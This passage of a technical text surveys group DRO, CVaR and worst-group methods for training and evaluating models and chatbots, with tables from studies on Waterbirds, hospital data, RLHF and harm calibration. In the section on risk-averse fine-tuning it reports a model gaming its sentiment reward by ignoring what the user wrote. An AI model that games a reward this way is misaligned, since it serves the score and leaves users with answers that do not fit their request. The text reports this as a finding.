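where η sets how fast the weights move. Take chatbot A from the earlier sections, which fails 2% of the time for four groups and 12% for group 5, and treat those rates as its training losses. With η = 10, group 5's weight rises from 20% to 40% in the first round. It would reach 65% and then 83% in the next two rounds if no loss changed. In practice the model improves on group 5 between rounds, and the group stops gaining weight once its loss no longer exceeds the others'.

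This training procedure carries out the adversary's game described earlier one step at a time. Adding CVaR's cap on the weights would make it train the model for group-level CVaR instead.

### Why a perfect fit defeats it

Large networks can memorise their training data. If the loss is zero on every training case, the average loss, CVaR and worst-group loss are all zero. These measures then give the algorithm no basis for favouring any group, even if the model will do badly on new cases from one of them.

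Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three data sets. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can do well in training by recognising the background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" make contradiction more likely. The researchers trained models either until they fitted the data almost perfectly or for a short time only. These are the accuracies for the worst group on new cases, in percent:

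| Data set | ERM, full fit | Group DRO, full fit | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, a technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This leaves some errors in the training data, and ERM tends to leave them in the small groups, where they hardly affect the average. Group DRO prevents that. It raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points even over ERM at its best, which is a fairer baseline than the early-stopped version that scored 6.7% on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was one to four points below that of fully trained ERM.

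The paper's text reports no benefit from group DRO when a network fits the training data perfectly, but its Waterbirds figures show a gain of almost 17 points. Many different networks can fit the same data perfectly, and the changing weights that group DRO gives each group may affect which one training produces.

Regularisation doesn't remove the problem of small samples. In one regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding *C*/√*n* to the training loss of a group with *n* cases, where the developer chooses *C*. This adds about eight times as much to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 images, as to that of the largest, which has 3,498.

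### Balancing the data and choosing the model

A much simpler method often does as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded training cases until every group was the size of the smallest. This leaves 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images. The training objective is still an average, but every group now has equal weight, and being male no longer predicts dark hair.

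Each method was run with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination. The version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data (cases held back for choosing among trained models) was then kept. The fourth data set, CivilComments, consists of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not.

| Worst-group accuracy, % | ERM | Balanced by discarding | Group DRO |
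|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead over balancing comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, balancing has a higher mean than group DRO (82.2% against 81.3%), and each pass through the data took about 5 minutes with balancing, compared with 39 for group DRO.

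ERM also does far better here than in the earlier experiments. On CelebA its worst-group accuracy is 79.7%, almost twice what Sagawa and colleagues found. Careful tuning explains part of this, and so does the measure used to pick the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues picked models by average accuracy instead, the mean fell to 57.9% for ERM and 65.6% for group DRO. ERM models picked by worst-group accuracy therefore beat group DRO models picked by average accuracy, 73.5% to 65.6%. In these tests, the measure mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. This helps developers who can label groups in a small validation set but not in all their training data.

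### When badly served users leave

These experiments use fixed data, so they don't show what happens when people stop using a system that serves them badly. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). Ordinary training may neglect a minority group, and some of its members then leave. The group's share of the next round of data shrinks, and the next model serves the remaining members even worse.

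Suppose a minority makes up 20% of users, and each new version drives away 10% of the minority and 2% of the majority. After ten versions, the minority's share is down to 9.6%. If the groups' failure rates are also 10% and 2%, the average failure rate falls from 3.6% to 2.8% only because the minority left faster. This is the same misleading improvement as with chatbot A.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a form of DRO that works even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to the minority. Like case-level CVaR, it limits the loss for any group above a chosen size. If a system performs poorly for a minority, minority users may stop using it, which leaves less data about them and can make later versions worse for them. This possibility is a reason to accept somewhat worse average performance now, before the minority's data disappear.

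### Hospital records and other tables

In medicine, ordinary training has been hard to improve on. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used five tasks from three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. The tasks were to predict deaths in hospital, stays of at least a week, and readmissions within 30 days. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race or ethnicity. They tried balanced sampling, a separate model for each group, selection by worst-group performance, and five forms of group DRO.

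These methods rarely improved on ordinary training with all the data, for the worst group or any other. Most of the exceptions were small gains in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks. For example, balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030. When patients were grouped by age, group DRO made predictions of death worse, particularly for younger patients.

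One likely reason is that a group's loss mostly followed how often its members died. The death rate was 4.1% in the oldest band and 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 44. Deaths are hard to predict, so group DRO may have concentrated on the oldest band even where better predictions were impossible. Oren and colleagues had the same problem with news articles. The form of group DRO that corrected for each band's death rate did the least damage. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ordinary training may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem.

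Changing the type of model can also improve worst-group accuracy more than changing the objective does. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model, in more than 340,000 configurations, on eight data sets covering subjects such as income, diabetes, crime and credit, with four groups in each. Tree models, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, minimised only the average loss, but they matched or beat the fairness and DRO methods on worst-group accuracy, apart from two shortfalls that were not statistically significant. On three of the four largest data sets, XGBoost, a tree model, was significantly better than group DRO on both overall and worst-group accuracy.

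This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Existing DRO methods can't train trees, so Gardner and colleagues applied them to neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. A developer with tabular data would still do well to try a tree model first.

### Which trade-offs are real

A trade-off between average and worst-group loss is unavoidable only when no single model can reach the lowest possible loss for every group at once. This happens when a system must give the same answer to people who need different ones. Suppose a model must predict one figure for the share of people who would answer yes to a survey question. The true share is 80% in a group that makes up 90% of people, and 20% in the group that makes up the rest. The loss for each group is the squared distance between the prediction and that group's true share. Predicting 74% gives the lowest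 average loss, 0.032, but the small group's loss is 0.29. Predicting 50% gives the lowest worst-group loss, 0.09 for both groups, but the average is then almost three times as high. No amount of data or computing power would remove this conflict, but it would disappear if the model were given each person's group and could predict a separate figure for each.

The Waterbirds groups have no such conflict, because the background doesn't change a bird's correct label. If raising accuracy for one group lowers it for another, the likely cause is scarce data, a limited model or imperfect training. More pictures of waterbirds on land could help the worst group without harming the others.

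A developer can check for imperfect training by comparing several models. The model trained for average performance should have the best average, and the model trained for worst-group performance should have the best worst-group result. If a third model does better than either one on that model's own measure, and chance doesn't explain the gap, the apparent trade-off between the two measures overstates the real one.

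### Choosing instructions for a language model

A worst-group objective can also guide decisions that leave the model unchanged. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose among 55 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message. Five language models answered medical and consumer-finance questions. Each question came in 24 phrasings, which served as the groups and differed in features such as language and how much the user seemed to know. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers on three kinds of shortcoming, giving each system prompt 72 scores.

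The next table shows the published results averaged over the ten combinations of model and subject. The results come from questions that were not used in the selection, and lower scores are better.

| How the researchers chose the prompt | Mean of all 72 | Mean of the worst 18 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 2.12 | 2.34 | 2.50 |
| Best average | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Best worst score | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
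| Mix of prompts | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.17 |

The paper's headline gain of 13.7% in the worst score is relative to using no added prompt. Choosing the prompt by its average score achieves about nine tenths of that gain. Choosing the prompt with the best worst score did no better overall than choosing by the average, and it gave a higher worst score on new questions in four of the ten combinations. The selection used only 20 questions per subject, and the highest of 72 scores depends heavily on luck.

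Their preferred method divides the answers among two to six prompts in fixed proportions. It minimises the worst expected score while keeping the average score on the selection questions within 0.5% of the best single prompt's. For example, if one prompt gives two groups losses of 1 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 1, using each prompt half the time lowers the worst expected loss from 3 to 2, although any one answer still has a loss of 1 or 3. Compared with choosing by the average, the method improved the mean of the worst 18 scores in all ten combinations, but only by about 0.03 points.

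### Training on the opinions of several groups

Training a language model usually involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. The standard objective is the average reward. Researchers have tested stricter objectives mostly on models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

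Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to match the opinions of different countries or of different groups of Americans. They compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards: the mean, the minimum, and their own method, APPA, which gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. In the harder of two tasks, the models ranked the possible answers to survey questions by popularity. Each cell gives the average score and then the lowest group's score, from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

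| Model and groups | Trained on the mean | Trained on the minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, countries | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, countries | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, countries | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Gemma-2-2B, US groups | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, US groups | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
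| Qwen3-0.6B, US groups | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

With the countries, training Llama on the minimum lowered the average by 0.075 and raised the lowest score by only 0.014. With the US groups, this trade-off was milder for both Llama and Gemma. In the other three rows, training on the minimum improved both the average and the lowest score.

APPA achieved a better average than training on the mean in five of the six rows, and a better minimum than training on the minimum in four. Neither simple objective reliably produced the best model by its own measure, so much of the apparent trade-off probably comes from the training. One possible cause is that the training reward takes the lowest group's score on each answer, whereas the reported minimum first averages each group's scores over all the questions. Some of the trade-off must be real, because the groups disagree about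 the answers.

The paper's largest gain for the worst-off group was 28% over training on the mean, with Gemma as the model and countries as the groups. But the original Gemma model already scored 0.434 for the worst-off group, so APPA improved on it by only 6%. The targets were another model's predictions of each group's opinions, which may differ from what people in those groups think.

### Training on the worst outputs

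*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies a tail measure to single outputs. Each round of training generates a batch of answers. Early rounds update the model on the whole batch, and later rounds gradually drop the better answers until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. Training on only that fraction from the start would give the model few good answers to learn from.

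In one task, the model had to finish a film review on a positive note, even if the opening was hostile. On the most hostile openings, GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, had a mean sentiment score of −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the CVaR version. GPT-J, with 6 billion, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. Chaudhary and colleagues also report better results than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, so the average reward did not fall. But the CVaR models were less fluent. Perplexity on ordinary positive reviews rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Making the measure stricter, by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, raised GPT-2's mean sentiment score over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

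The paper's examples show a different danger, which is that the model can score well by ignoring what the user wrote. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The CVaR-trained model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raises the sentiment score but doesn't fit the rest of the review. Training on the worst cases gives more weight to the prompts where ignoring the user's text may be an easy way to raise the score.

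Ordinary RLHF may leave rare bad outputs in place because it directly lowers an output's probability only when the model generates it, so progress slows as bad outputs become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to find bad outputs so that the main model can learn to avoid them. In a toy test, a small model, DistilGPT2, completed one phrase with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), which made it possible to calculate the exact probability of an output containing a listed word, usually a swear word. Ordinary training soon stopped reducing that probability. The new method reduced it much further from the same number of samples, with almost no difference in average reward. In this small case, better sampling reduced a failure that might have seemed necessary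 for a high average reward.

### Controlling the whole spectrum of harm

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to control spectral measures of harm. They started from Safe RLHF, an existing method that scores helpfulness and harm separately. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm cost below a limit. Their method replaces that limit with a comparison of two whole distributions of cost, one from the new model and one from the model before RLHF. At each position *u*, from the lowest cost to the highest, it takes the amount by which the new cost is below the old one. The weighted total of these improvements must reach a target κ:

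$$\int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\big(Q_{\text{old}}(u)-Q_{\text{new}}(u)\big)_+\,du \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

If no position gets worse, the spectral risk falls by at least κ. But the formula includes only improvements. Suppose half the old model's answers have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 10, while half the new model's have a loss of −20 and half have a loss of 12. With equal weights the total is 10, which meets the researchers' target of 10 even though the worse half has become more harmful. If the spectrum put all its weight on the worse half, the total would be 0 and the new model would miss the target.

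The next table compares several spectra with Safe RLHF, which gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the model before RLHF. The figures are means over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign. A negative cost difference means less harm on average.

| Weighting of harm costs | Safe answers, % | Average cost compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5 | −7.9 ± 11.2 |
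| Linear, φ(u) = 2u | 94 ± 3 | +7.3 ± 7.6 |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | −8.2 ± 11.0 |
| CVaR | 97 ± 0 | +12.5 ± 2.8 |
| Value-at-risk | 88 ± 10 | +66.1 ± 46.7 |

The CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst answers and had the highest share of safe answers, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, by about 9% of the reduction that Safe RLHF had achieved over the earlier model. The CVaR version was also less helpful, as measured by the reward model. The most direct test of the risk measure is the comparison with equal weighting, which uses the same training method. In that comparison, the five-point gain in safe answers is no larger than the variation between runs. The safety scores also came from the same cost model used in training.

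Chittepu and colleagues therefore tested the models separately on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of requests and more harmful on 25%, a gap well within the variation between runs. The version trained with the exponential spectrum, which gives every answer some weight, did better. It was rated less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of requests and more harmful on 20%, and was about as helpful.

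## Can tail and worst-group figures be estimated reliably?

The three chatbots' failure rates were given, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate such rates from a limited number of test cases. Chance distorts the worst figures more than the average. The estimate may be too high or too low, depending on the measure, so the evaluator needs to report a confidence bound with it.

### Why the worst observed group looks too bad

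Suppose a chatbot fails exactly 5% of the time for each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tests it on 100 cases per group. The standard error of each observed rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. Over repeated tests, the highest of the 20 observed rates will average about 9.4%, so a chatbot that fails every group equally often will usually appear to fail one group almost twice as often as the rest.

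The expected worst rate falls to about 6.3% with 1,000 cases per group. It is also about 6.3% if the evaluator divides the original 2,000 cases into five groups instead of 20. Two evaluators could publish different worst-group figures for the same system just because one used finer groups.

The evaluator can tell a real disparity from chance by calculating how high the worst group's failure rate would be likely to go if all the groups had the same true rate. Here, at least one group would reach 13 failures only about 3% of the time, so 13 failures would be good evidence of a disparity, but nine would be quite ordinary. The evaluator can estimate how bad the worst group is by picking it using half of the cases and measuring its failure rate on the other half. This removes the upward bias from the chosen group's estimate, but that group may have been chosen by chance and not actually be the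 worst.

CVaR over groups has a smaller upward bias than the worst observed rate. At α = 0.2 it is the mean of the four highest observed rates, about 8% here. It also varies less from one test to the next, typically by about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.4 for the worst rate.

### A group with no observed failures

Small groups can produce the opposite error. If a group's true failure rate is 12%, as group 5's is with chatbot A, a test of 20 cases has an 8% chance of containing no failures.

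After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the rate *p* at which that result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 20 cases, the bound is 13.9%. It takes 59 cases without a failure to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

An evaluator who wants the bounds for 20 groups to all hold at once with 95% confidence can require 99.75% confidence for each. The upper bound then rises to 26% for the group with no failures in 20 cases, compared with about 20% for a group with nine failures in 100 cases. The group with the lowest observed failure rate can therefore have the highest upper bound.

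### How much data CVaR needs

When CVaR runs over single cases, only about α*n* of the *n* test cases fall in the tail. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a standard error for large samples. In terms of the tail fraction, it is

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{SD}\big(\max(X,t)\big)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

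where X is the loss on a case, *t* is the threshold at which the tail begins and SD is the standard deviation. For example, if losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the figures are:

| Tail fraction α | True CVaR | Standard error with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.61 | 0.09 | 9,000 |
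| 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.45 | 199,000 |

For small α, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. The maximum is even harder to estimate. The largest of 1,000 such losses averages 7.5 and the largest of 10,000 averages 9.8, so a bigger test doesn't bring the figure closer to any fixed value.

Case-level CVaR estimated from a sample tends to be too low because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula picks the threshold that gives the lowest value for that particular sample. For example, with 100 exponential losses and α = 0.01, the tail is the single largest loss, which averages 5.19, while the true CVaR is 5.61. CVaR over noisy group averages, however, tends to be too high.

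### Testing thousands of groups at once

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 groups, far too many to test one by one. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* proves that when *G* groups are equally common, detecting a gap of ε between some group's rate and the average requires on the order of *G*/ε² cases. Even if evaluators tolerate a 45% error rate, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, no test can handle more than about 200,000 groups with 50,000 cases and a gap of 10 points.

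Replacing the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps reduces the requirement. For equally common groups, it is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{G}}{\alpha\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^4}.$$

The test needs fewer cases because it uses pairs of cases from the same group instead of estimating each group's failure rate. It checks whether both cases in a pair fail more often than the overall failure rate would predict. This estimates the variance of the failure rates across groups, which is always at least α times the square of the CVaR. Same-group pairs start to appear once the number of cases approaches √*G*, for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday.

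Evaluators who can choose whom to test can do better by picking groups at random and taking two cases from each. The number of cases needed then doesn't depend on *G*, as long as every group is small enough. In a simulation with 1,024 equally common groups, 100 cases sampled by group gave almost perfect results, but the disparity was very large, with a rate of 5% in a fifth of the groups and 50% in the others.

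The guarantees cover only yes-or-no losses and require that no group have more than a share α of the total weight. They also apply only to telling perfect equality apart from a CVaR of at least ε, so a system with small disparities may pass or fail. When ε and α are both 0.1, the second term in the formula is a million, so if the unstated constants are similar, the proven saving begins only at around 10,000 groups.

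Passing the test doesn't show that every group's gap is small. If one of 1,000 equal groups has a gap of 50 points and the others have almost none, the CVaR of the gaps at α = 0.1 is only about half a point.

### Estimating the worst subpopulation

Li and colleagues' measure, the worst average loss of any subpopulation above a given size, poses a different problem. Each patient supplies one loss, so nobody observes the average loss for people with a particular combination of age, race and medical history. Li and colleagues estimate it in two stages. They first train a model on part of the data to predict the loss from the chosen attributes V. On the remaining data, they calculate the CVaR of the predictions and then correct it:

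$$\widehat W_\alpha = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\hat\mu(V)\big) + \frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{predicted tail}}\big(X_i-\hat\mu(V_i)\big).$$

Here μ̂ is the predicted loss and X is the actual loss. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and α is 0.1. If the 100 cases with the highest predicted losses have a mean predicted loss of 0.30 but a mean actual loss of 0.24, the correction is −0.06 and the estimate is 0.24. The estimate is essentially the mean actual loss of the people for whom the first model predicted the highest losses. The procedure is then repeated with the two parts of the data swapped, and the final estimate is the mean of the results.

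Using separate data to pick the worst group and to measure its loss avoids the upward bias that comes from doing both on the same cases. The estimate can still be too low. If the first model misses the people the system serves worst, the estimate will describe another subpopulation with a lower loss.

Li and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the chance that a 95% confidence interval around the estimate contains the true value approaches 95%, even if the first model learns fairly slowly. The proof assumes that average losses vary continuously near the edge of the tail, which isn't true of a short list of groups. For finite samples, they give error bounds that grow in proportion to 1/α and depend on how well the first model predicts losses.

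They also reverse the calculation for an evaluator who can state the highest acceptable loss but not α. The evaluator can look for the smallest α at which the measure stays within that limit. If that α is 0.08, every subpopulation that makes up at least 8% of people has an acceptable average loss.

### Upper bounds that hold for any sample size

*Quantile Risk Control* puts a confidence bound on the whole distribution of losses, then uses that bound to bound the average, CVaR and every other weighted average of quantiles. These bounds all hold simultaneously, so an evaluator can choose α after seeing the data without invalidating the guarantee.

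This flexibility can make the bounds loose. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical way to bound the distribution, allows for an error of about 4.3 percentage points at every quantile with 1,000 cases and 95% confidence. For CVaR at α = 0.05, the bound must then assign the maximum possible loss to 86% of the tail. *Quantile Risk Control* uses statistics that give tighter bounds at the extremes.

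Atbir and colleagues bound the CVaR over groups for a trained model, using a framework called PAC-Bayes. The developer starts with a probability distribution over possible models, and the bound becomes looser the further the training data move the developer away from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1,

$$\text{true CVaR} \le \text{observed CVaR} + \sqrt{\sum_g \pi_g\,\frac{K+\ln(2G\sqrt{n_g}/\delta)}{2\alpha n_g}},$$

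where *n_g* is the number of cases in group *g* and K measures how far training moved the distribution. Even with K = 0, five equal groups of 200 cases, 95% confidence and α = 0.4 add 22 points. Chatbot A's CVaR of 7% would come with a guarantee of only 29%. With 2,000 cases per group, the addition would be about 7.5 points.

Atbir and colleagues also trained models by minimising the bound itself. They tested this on four data sets with classes of very unequal size, such as one in which oil spills make up 4% of the cases, treating each class as a group. The bound was tightest at high values of α, but those values didn't give the best classification scores, so a developer can't choose α by looking for the lowest bound.

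### Calibrating an automated judge

Evaluators of language models often rely on software to score harm, because human ratings are expensive. Chen and colleagues use a smaller set of human ratings to control the tail of harm as people would judge it. For each prompt in this set, a language model generates many answers, and both people and software rate them. For each possible cutoff on the software's score, the method records the worst human rating among each prompt's answers that score below the cutoff. It then chooses the highest cutoff such that, there and at every lower cutoff, an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of those ratings stays under a limit. In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the chosen cutoff.

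The guarantee holds even if the software rates answers poorly, but the cutoff will then be stricter, so the system will have to generate more answers before one passes. The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same population as the rated ones. The paper also claims control with finite samples, but its theorem holds only in the limit as the number of prompts grows.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, an open language model, and kept CVaR within the chosen limits. They used Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, instead of human raters, and a version of it retrained on a biased sample as the software.

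The method can fail with small samples. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied it to image and text classification with 200 calibration cases. It kept CVaR under the limit in only about 84% of 1,000 repetitions, too few for the confidence they required. Two older methods stayed under the limit every time but were too cautious. When the goal was to limit the share of objects a program missed in photographs, the better of these two made the program list 6.8 objects per picture on average. Shi and colleagues' own method needed 3.3 and stayed under the limit 96% of the time.

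Their method sorts the calibration losses, and 200 losses divide the range of possible losses into 201 intervals. If new cases come from the same population, every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. The method simulates many of these allocations, assigns each new case the highest loss in its interval, and calculates the confidence bound from the resulting CVaRs. The evaluator has to know the maximum possible loss because it is the upper end of the top interval.

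### When losses have no upper limit

Some losses, such as financial damage, have no natural maximum, and a few enormous values may dominate any sample. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) study such heavy-tailed losses in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*. If the losses have a finite variance, the error in CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the variance is infinite and only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/∛*n*, so halving it takes eight times as much data. In both cases the error bound is proportional to 1/α. The researchers prove that no method can improve on these rates without stronger assumptions.

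Mulumudi and colleagues also construct a case in which one system truly has a lower CVaR than another, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse the observed ranking. This becomes less likely as the sample grows, but only slowly. When losses are heavy-tailed, a single observation can also reverse a ranking by average, although Mulumudi and colleagues present this problem as a difference between CVaR and the average. In a sample of 1,000, one loss of 1,000 adds about 1 to the average and about 20 to CVaR at α = 0.05.

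One defence is to split the sample into blocks, cap extreme losses, calculate the CVaR objective in each block and take the median. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that this limits the effect of a small share of corrupted data. They consider it impractical for training models with many parameters. It is more practical for evaluating a finished system, which requires optimising only the threshold *t*.

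### Mislabelled cases

CVaR magnifies the effect of labeling errors that make good answers look like failures. If graders wrongly fail 2% of a perfect system's answers, its measured average failure rate is 2%, but its measured case-level CVaR at α = 0.05 is 40%.

*DORO* (2021) proposes a training method that drops the cases with the highest losses at each step and applies a robust measure such as CVaR to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a similar filter as an "optimistic" layer added to a cautious objective. The filter cannot distinguish a labelling error from a genuine disaster. Suppose ten of 1,000 cases have a loss of 10 and the rest have none, so that CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2. Dropping the five worst cases lowers CVaR to about 1. The lower figure is right if five of the ten labels were wrong, but it hides half of the harm if all ten failures were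 real.

Trimming may also remove the wrong cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives an example in which the outliers lie close to the model's starting point. Their losses are low, so the algorithm keeps them, discards good data and moves the model towards the outliers. The paper therefore describes the algorithm as a heuristic.

People can often recheck the tail of an evaluation by hand, since the worst 5% of 1,000 cases is only 50 answers. They should also recheck a random sample of the other answers, because rechecking only the tail corrects false failures but misses false passes, which makes the system look better than it is.

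### What a published figure needs beside it

Anyone who publishes a tail or worst-group figure should state:

- what counts as a loss, and the highest loss possible
- whether the tail consists of cases or groups, and what share of them it includes
- how many groups there were, how many cases each had, and whether the evaluators defined them before seeing the results
- whether the same cases served to pick the worst group and to measure its loss
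- a confidence bound, and whether it covers one group or all of them together, and small samples or only large ones
- who or what scored the answers, and how the evaluators treated extreme or doubtful scores
- where the cases came from, since a bound for one population may fail for another.

For the chatbot with 20 groups, the statement might begin: "We defined 20 groups in advance and tested 100 cases in each. The highest observed failure rate was 9%, for group 14. With 95% confidence, no group's true rate exceeds about 20%." Evaluators should add that a highest rate of 9% would be expected by chance if every group's true rate were 5%.

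## Can the choice of a measure be postponed or avoided?

Nobody has to choose a risk measure when one system does at least as well as another under every measure a cautious person might use. Otherwise, a developer can leave the choice to others, either by building a model with adjustable caution or by publishing results for every tail fraction α. Neither removes the need to define the groups and the loss first.

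### When every measure agrees

Suppose the health service finds a fourth chatbot, D, which fails 3, 3, 3, 5 and 6% of the time for the five equal groups. The table shows a running total of each chatbot's failure rates, starting with the group it serves worst.

| Chatbot | Worst group | Worst two | Worst three | Worst four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
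| C | 9 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

D's total is the lowest, or tied for lowest, in every column. Dividing the totals by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives CVaR at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The tail totals change linearly between those points, so D's CVaR is no higher than the others' at any α. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance.

D scores at least as well as A, B and C under every spectral measure, because each of these measures is a weighted average of CVaRs with no negative weights. With φ(u) = 2u, for example, D scores 4.64% and A scores 5.6%. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) cites the more general result that anyone who is risk-averse in the economists' sense will prefer the dominant option. For losses, that includes people who use the power means or the entropic measure. The health service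 can therefore choose D without settling the dispute over axioms.

Value-at-risk can still disagree. At α = 0.4 it is 2% for A and 3% for D.

Some patients would also disagree. Switching from A to D raises the failure rate by 1 point for groups 1 to 3 and by 3 points for group 4, and lowers it by 6 points for group 5. The total number of failures stays the same, but some move from the worst-served group to better-served ones. No spectral measure ranks D as worse than A, although a patient in group 1 has a reason to prefer A.

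Dominance also occurs in real data. If every language in the *HealMed* test has equal weight, Gemma's CVaR is lower than Qwen's at every α, even though Qwen makes fewer errors in most of the languages. At α = 1 the margin is small enough that chance could reverse it.

Without D, choosing a measure is necessary again, because none of A, B and C dominates another. A's total is lower than B's for the worst three groups but higher for the worst two. C's total is lower than A's for the worst group but higher for the worst two. B's total is lower than C's for the worst three groups but higher for the worst four.

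### Ranking systems that don't dominate one another

Even true dominance may not show up in a test. A and D have the same true average, so D's measured average would be higher than A's about half the time, and neither would then seem to dominate.

Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how close one system comes to dominating another. Let S(α) be α times CVaR, the area under the worst part of the loss curve. The violation ratio for system X against system Y is

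$$\varepsilon(X,Y)=\frac{\int_0^1 \big(S_X(\alpha)-S_Y(\alpha)\big)_+^2\,d\alpha}{\int_0^1 \big(S_X(\alpha)-S_Y(\alpha)\big)^2\,d\alpha}.$$

The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. For the chatbots, it is 0.26 for A against B, 0.07 for A against C and 0.33 for B against C. Reversing a pair gives 1 minus the original ratio. Averaging each chatbot's ratios against the other two gives 0.17 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.80 for C, so the order is A, B, C.

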